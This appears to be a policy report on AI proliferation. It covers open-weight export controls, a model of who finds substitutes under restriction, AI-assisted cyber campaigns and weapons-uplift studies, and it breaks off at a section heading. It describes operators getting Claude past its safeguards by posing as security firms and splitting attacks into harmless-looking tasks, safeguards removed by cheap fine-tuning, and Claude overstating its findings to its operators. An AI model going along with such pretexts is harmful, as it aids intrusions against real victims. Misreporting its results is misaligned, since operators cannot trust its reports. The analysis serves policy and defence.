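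Published models are the easiest kind for an Iranian agency to get, but a licence requirement can't keep public information from anyone, and requiring a licence before publication raises a free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. American law also can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights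 in China.

Khawam nevertheless argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The exemption does not apply until an American developer publishes its model's weights. After publication, users still need chips, and most rent a cloud company's servers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

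The government might also use contracts to control American companies' use of Chinese models. The technology blog Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks that downloading weights may count as an exempt transfer of "information". The government could more easily restrict a contract under which an American company pays Moonshot to run Kimi K3 for it. All these measures work best on companies that want to obey the law, since an intelligence service that already has three suitable servers and a downloaded copy can run the model without a cloud account or a contract.

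### Who finds a substitute first

Restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, using a scenario in which a developer keeps a powerful AI model restricted and two groups look for substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as hospital IT departments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, have fewer options.

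Each group finds a substitute at a random time, independently of the other. The rates are λ_S a year for the sophisticated adversaries and λ_D a year for the defenders. For a group with rate λ, the chance of having a substitute within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. Rates of 0.5 for a foreign release, 0.3 for distillation and 0.15 for theft, for instance, would give a total of 0.95.

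Commey then adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability under the restriction, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, each group gets a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the access it would have had if the developer had released the model immediately. This fraction rises with λ, so the restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey's starting values, with ρ at 0.35, give the following results.

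| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of a substitute within one year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted access kept under the restriction | 73% | 67% |
| Rise in the one-year chance if the developer releases the model now | 39 points | 50 points |

The result holds on average, but at these rates the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 percent of the time (0.70 divided by 1.65).

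The rates are illustrative, and Commey says nobody has measured them. The four-to-seven-month lag of open models behind closed ones does not measure either rate, because a spy may steal a model before any open equivalent exists, and a small hospital may take years to start using a model that anybody can download.

Open releases also make the asymmetry less important. When Zhipu publishes a model, spies and hospitals can download it on the same day. If such releases add 2 a year to both rates, the average waits fall to about 4.1 and 4.4 months, and the adversaries' advantage in discounted access shrinks from six percentage points to one. The restriction then favours adversaries only slightly, but it also delays everybody only briefly.

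The gap stays wide if defenders can't use the open model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is far more than the minimum needed to hold its weights and well out of reach for most hospitals. Governments could also widen the gap. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the US and Chinese governments both planned to restrict open-weight models. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would slow the defenders who obeyed it but not foreign intelligence services.

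### Why this is not a case for release

Commey's result shows who gains access under a restriction, but not that publishing the weights would be better. The main reason is that a third group, opportunistic criminals, can't steal weights or run a distillation campaign, so their chance of finding a substitute within a year may be close to zero. Publishing the weights raises their chance of access to 100 percent, an increase twice as large as the defenders'. Whether the defenders' extra protection outweighs this depends on how many such criminals there are and how much damage they do.

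Release is also irreversible, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off in June. λ_D might instead be higher than λ_S. If λ_S were 0.2 and λ_D were 1.5, release would add about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' one-year chance as to the defenders'.

Commey scores four policies by their benefits minus the expected harm, first at the starting values and then at 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

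| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, at once | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Although the starting values assume that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, giving defenders early access does slightly better than immediate release. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. The share for controlled access runs from 8 percent with narrower ranges to 32 percent with wider ones.

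Whether controlled access is the best option depends more on the level of casual misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, and in 38 percent in the highest. Its share falls only from 25 to 13 percent between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries' substitution. A government that wanted to settle the argument would therefore benefit from finding out how many new attackers a release creates, as well as how fast China catches up.

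Commey's results probably overstate how well releasing open weights with safeguards works. Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of casual misuse, because casual users won't bother to remove them. But once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and published the result, everyone else can download that version.

### A head start for defenders

Early access for selected defenders is already a policy of sorts. Anthropic used it for Mythos Preview in April, and the exemption of 26 June let it provide Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The head start is useful only if the defenders have put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of this as

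P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

Commey starts with a μ of 2.5, meaning defenders take about five months on average to finish repairs. With λ_S at 0.95, a six-month window succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unlimited one 72 percent. A two-week window, about as long as Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3, succeeds 9 percent of the time. If defenders are slow (μ of 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ_S of 4), a full year succeeds only 11 percent of the time. After the first few months, speeding up repairs therefore helps much more than lengthening the window. Commey would tie the public release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, which seems better than picking a date.

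It is hard to judge from outside how quickly flaws are repaired. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes information about flaws found with AI to the government and to infrastructure operators, but the announcement included no figures on repair times. Coverage is also a problem, because the list for early access is likely to include a bank with a large security team but not a rural water company.

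Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's response team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis on its own copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, working through more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident doesn't show how often this happens. Commey suggests that providers set up an emergency mode for identified responders, or that critical operators keep a vetted model on their own machines.

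### Allies who can lose access

The June order showed countries without a frontier developer that Washington was willing to cut them off, and left them wondering when it might do so again. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August, stress that the government acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the provider was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

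Allies can lose access while their attackers keep it. A hospital in Lyon that depends on Fable loses it on the day of the order. A hacking group that uses an open-weight model is unaffected, and one that uses a hosted model under a false American name may get around any restriction short of a complete shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Washington can restore access selectively, as it did with its trusted partners, and demand something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

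They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison explains why American assurances may not be enough, but it is of little practical use to allies, because a frontier model falls behind within months while a navigation system can serve for decades. The cost of a final training run has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI.

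Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries not to try to train frontier models. A country can run existing models on servers it controls for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, and keeping copies of lawfully obtained open weights in case Washington restricts which Chinese models its allies may use.

They don't think the danger is immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and much defensive work doesn't need the best model. Losing Fable for 18 days probably left most networks only slightly less protected. A longer cut-off during a wave of attacks using comparable models would be more serious. Washington has a reason not to impose one, because American companies earn income from foreign customers, but that did not prevent the order in June.

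### Where the users go

Closing open models as well would leave these countries with fewer alternatives, and some of their users would look for less visible ones. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction without a supervised alternative drives people to unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, without a matching reduction in the risk.

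The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey concerns employees breaking office rules about hosted chatbots, where the penalty is small and the tools are easy to reach. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evaded the controls but not how many sales the controls prevented. Showing that restriction fails would require comparing the users who moved elsewhere with those who gave up, and neither example does this.

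An essay in Lawfare, an American site on national security law, suggests that American efforts to preserve a lead by denying access may have sped up its loss. It reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The figures show that users have alternatives to American models, but they are weak evidence that restrictions caused the shift, because American developers were free to publish weights for nearly all of that time and the Chinese models were much cheaper.

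Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address a weakness that closed models share. In a 2024 study, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than 20 cents. This is a fair warning about hosted fine-tuning, but a provider that hosts the model can still inspect the examples and test the result.

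Gomes would rather put the safeguards in the chips, so that a chip could verify what it was running wherever the weights came from. That would take years, because existing chips lack the necessary features and countries would have to agree on inspections. In the meantime, a cheap, monitored service would probably keep many ordinary users from moving elsewhere, though Gomes acknowledges that it would not stop those trying to avoid oversight.

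## Cyberattacks by states and criminals using AI

Public evidence of harm from AI proliferation is strongest for cyberattacks. Investigators have tested what models can do and have also described real intrusions in which a model did much of the hacking, some of them with identifiable victims.

### Five stages of an intrusion

Suppose a group wants a hospital's patient records. It first lists the hospital's computers and services that anyone can reach from the internet, including some that staff have forgotten. It then looks for flaws, such as outdated software or an unchanged default password, and uses one to get in. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the group moves through the network, collecting passwords and digital keys that open other machines. Finally, it finds the records, copies them and works out which are valuable.

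AI saves the most labour at the beginning and end of a cyberattack. Listing a target's network services and reading stolen files are tedious jobs that split easily into small pieces, and a model can do them for many targets at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the model mapped networks with almost no guidance and worked most independently when sorting stolen data.

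Models have been less successful at the middle stages. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published results from a simulated attack on a company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt, but none finished it. The models did much worse at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

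Newer models do better, but unevenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the easy challenges but did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A human expert's judgment of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to which networks a model can break into.

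### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to hack organisations. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators pretended to work for legitimate security companies and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

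Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the step from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Operators contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the time in these examples. The human share of the whole campaign was larger, presumably because people also chose the targets and checked the results. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate of the human share probably leaves out much of the time the group spent building its system.

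The group succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, though these included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, so using it saved them less labour.

Anthropic named no victims, did not explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state, and published no technical traces that other investigators could check. Its account of what Claude did is more reliable, because Anthropic had the logs. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so independent analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the new elements were the way the group coordinated the tools and the volume of work. Using a hosted American model was also a weakness for a spy agency,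 because Anthropic could close the group's accounts, which it did over the following ten days. It also warned the affected organisations.

Later operators seem to have relied less on a single provider. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a July 2026 campaign against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for planning and Claude Code to run commands. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so finding it in an attack does not prove that the attackers used a Claude model.

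### The South Korean breaches

A series of breaches at South Korean financial companies began to come to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected, while two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported 119 and 89 (Lee, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026). If those totals are right, well over half of the people affected were customers of other firms. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would help a telephone fraudster pose as a bank employee.

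Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, links the breaches to ARTEX running on a DeepSeek model and calls South Korea "an early warning".

Korean and international reporting supports the committee's account of the tool, but does not point to the Chinese state. The most detailed findings came from the American security company CrowdStrike. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker had used ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and had used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who was after money. The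 headline of *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) calls the attacker Chinese, but speaking Chinese does not establish a person's nationality or employer. A week after the first disclosures, the police did not yet know whether they were looking for one person or an organised group.

The case is therefore better evidence about cheap autonomous tools than about Chinese policy. It also doesn't show that the attacker needed Chinese models, since at least one of the models was American. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI had made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". He may well be right in general, but these breaches can't confirm it until the attacker's identity and skill level are known.

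The breaches may also have reduced customers' trust in the banks. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3 percent at the five largest lenders, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Such deposits also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, including the end of a quarter, so the breaches probably caused only part of the drop, if any.

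### What British and American agencies saw

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Three months later software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

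By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed hacking frameworks like ARTEX, used with either cheap open models or hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks gave attackers speed, persistence and thoroughness at low cost, but the tools they provided were already available to a typical attacker. They also left plenty of signs for defenders to notice, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use.

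The NCSC did not say how many attacks there had been, and its message had changed quickly. When it launched its annual review on 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The review covers the year to 31 August, so it would have missed an increase that began in September. The two statements may also refer to different things, since an intruder who finds a forgotten password isn't exploiting a newly discovered flaw.

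The FBI issued the main American warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Since at least October, attackers had been using AI against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the FBI to use that term for AI, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

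According to the FBI, these attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. A hospital that fixes only the flaws individually rated most severe may therefore still leave attackers a way to reach its records. But the FBI named no victims or culprits, and "targeting" an organisation can mean anything from probing its website to stealing its data. CISA provided better evidence of actual incidents the same week, when it said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

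ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw an attack tool, since removing the original copy had little effect on its spread. Its developers released it in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), searches up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

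### A harder test network

The attacks agencies saw in the autumn relied mostly on cheap models and old weaknesses. Tests of the best closed models suggest a larger danger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated attack later used to test Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute then built harder networks, and two OpenAI models have now beaten the hardest, Zero Energy.

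The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route planted by its builders. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74 percent.

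The test conditions helped the models because their cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The missing security team is probably the most important difference from a real attack, because AI intruders' main weakness is that their activity is easy to notice. But a real team would have little time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began at midnight could be over before the day shift arrived. That run cost an estimated $50 in computing.

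An attacker with an ordinary account can't use these models as the institute did without getting past the safeguards, so attackers are more likely to use open-weight models. The institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months. Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a comparable open model would appear between January and April 2027 on that estimate. It could well take longer, because open models lag further on long attacks.

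### What states and criminals gain

The governments of China and Russia already had hackers skilled enough to carry out attacks without AI. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran, were behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over one year. The figure does not show how many of those attacks used AI.

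AI mainly gives states more labour for hacking. A spy agency with 50 good operators has to choose which foreign ministries and companies to target, and may leave the less important ones alone. If an AI model does most of the routine work, the agency can target more of them and read more of what it steals. AI helps less against the most important targets, because the agency would have assigned its best people to them anyway and a tool that is easy to detect might expose an operation that took years to prepare.

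A criminal who could never have written an exploit may also be able to supervise a program that does, but is less likely than an expert to notice when the program invents results. Lower costs also make more victims worth attacking. Suppose a small clinic has a 1 percent chance of paying a $20,000 ransom, so an attempt brings in $200 on average. Twenty hours of expert work at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the attack would lose money. With $50 of computing instead, it would be profitable. The clinic was protected mainly by the cost of an expert's time, and it loses that protection even if its security stays the same. Criminals also have less need for stealth if they plan to encrypt the clinic's files and demand a ransom the next day.

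North Korea gains in both ways, since it employs skilled hackers and steals for money. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that groups linked to the country stole billions in digital assets in 2025. According to CFOtech Asia, one group doubled its operations with AI-generated identities, and another tripled its pace with fake recruiters and synthetic video meetings. In these cases AI helped the groups deceive people, which is often easier than breaking into a well-run network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, and the increase in activity doesn't show how much extra money AI brought in.

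A proxy is a group that attacks on a government's behalf or with its tolerance. Some proxies may have been willing to attack but had few experts, and a government can now help make up for that by pointing them to a public tool and an AI model. Shared tools also make a government's link to a proxy harder to prove. Investigators often recognise a group by its custom software, but the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so finding it on a victim's computer does little to show which kind of group attacked.

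### Attack against defence

AI also helps developers find and repair flaws in their software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. Once users install these patches, attackers can no longer exploit the flaws they fix.

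Installing patches is the slow part of fixing software flaws. The number of known flaws that remain unpatched at any time is roughly the rate at which patches arrive multiplied by the time it takes to install them. A hospital that receives 100 relevant patches a month and takes a month to install each one has about 100 unpatched flaws. If AI triples the number of patches, the hospital will have about 300, unless it keeps the total at 100 by installing each patch within ten days. Attackers can also study each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Early access for selected defenders gets patches written sooner, but doesn't make the hospital install them faster.

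After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised connecting less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Connecting less helps even against flaws nobody has found yet. Patching within hours is hard for a hospital that has to make sure an update won't disable its scanners, and old equipment may no longer receive updates.

Attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attacks would grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely. One plausible reason for the difference is that mistakes do attackers less harm. A criminal whose agent crashes a server loses one target out of hundreds, while a bank whose defensive agent does the same disrupts the services the agent was meant to protect. The FBI nevertheless recommends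 automating a few narrow steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having people review them afterwards. South Korean authorities are considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that the banks can use AI defences. This could help the banks react faster, but it would also open connections that an intruder might use.

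For most organisations, the more urgent problem is basic security. The NCSC says established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

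Zero Energy weakens that conclusion, because its builders had strengthened the network and left no deliberate way in. Good practice will probably stop most attackers who use cheap models today, but it may not be enough against a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Defenders may benefit more in the longer run, because a flaw stays closed once everyone has installed the fix, provided that developers don't add new flaws as quickly. In the meantime, attackers have the advantage, especially against organisations that run old software and don't monitor their networks at night.

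## Biological, chemical and battlefield weapons

Someone building a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, while a hacker needs little more than a computer. A model that can answer every question about a virus may therefore add little to what its user can do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. To measure uplift, they give one group AI and the internet and a similar group only the internet, then compare the results. If 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second finish a task, the uplift is twofold.

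### Novices with a chatbot

AI helps novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as possible. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

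Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. The tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy research. Participants had to work out the methods themselves.

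| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks: researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the three core tasks: outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The result for the core tasks was four people against five, a difference well within chance. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

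So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for novices from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a modest one. The forecast came from a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, whose respondents included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They expected far more success in both of the trial's groups than there was, so people who know the field well had underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

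The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. A reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND suggests that bad advice mattered too. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on step might therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

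A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift, though how much more is a guess. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a weak safeguard. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants were given the laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working process.

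### Tools that design molecules

Biological design tools are more specialised than chatbots. They are trained on DNA, proteins or other molecules, and propose new ones with properties the user wants. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, used one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. To reduce the risk of misuse, they had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

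MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) describes an older chemistry experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model produced 40,000 candidates in six hours, but the researchers did not make any of them.

Both experiments suggest that design tools mainly help people who already have laboratories. A lone attacker with a list of 300 designs has no way to tell which 16 work, because that requires building and testing them. Evidence about general models and chemical weapons is thinner. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The tests point to weak safeguards, but they didn't measure uplift because they had no comparison group.

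### What a state gains

Suppose a small group has a 30 percent chance of designing a weapon well, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials and a 10 percent chance of managing production. Its chance of doing all three is 0.3 percent. If AI raises the chance of a good design to 90 percent, the overall chance triples but is still below 1 percent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the other stages can be. It had trained scientists and a lot of money, and it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts with biological agents failed.

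A state with its own programme has already solved most of these problems. U.S. Intelligence Community analysts judge that China, North Korea and Russia can probably produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. They also report that Russia's military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. They attribute none of this to AI. AI can save these states' scientists time and help them explore more designs, including new agents that might evade existing tests and treatments. A trial with novices provides very little evidence about this benefit because a state's scientists, unlike novices, know which answers are wrong.

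The best public evidence about state-linked scientists comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for work on a family of dangerous viruses at a state-associated laboratory. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited that researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic believes these gave mostly clerical help.

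Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it doesn't name the countries involved. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversaries' state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases establish that state-linked laboratories want American models enough to evade the restrictions on them, but not that a weapons programme has gained anything.

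### What China's military buys

Evidence about conventional weapons is more direct, though much of it concerns plans and purchases. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range, a network on which personnel practise, and requested support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A notice in October 2024 sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, and another in January 2026 sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system.

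These notices come from the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. They show what the military wanted, but the committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, but not what anyone discussed there. In June 2025 a senior State Department official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence.

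In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers have also distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build their own systems. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) adds that the aim was often a small, specialised model that could run locally. A ship or field headquarters can use such a model without connecting to a distant data centre. But researchers publish and patent for many reasons, and most of what they describe may never reach a military unit.

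Claims about advertised systems deserve even more caution. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That speed doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

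Anthropic found that a user in China had built 12 versions of a planning program with Claude. Anthropic links the user to research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over several days. Partway through development, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic has no evidence that the armed forces adopted the software. The user had connected it to a model on an internal network, so closing the Claude account probably didn't stop the work.

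### Drones, ships and a failed rocket

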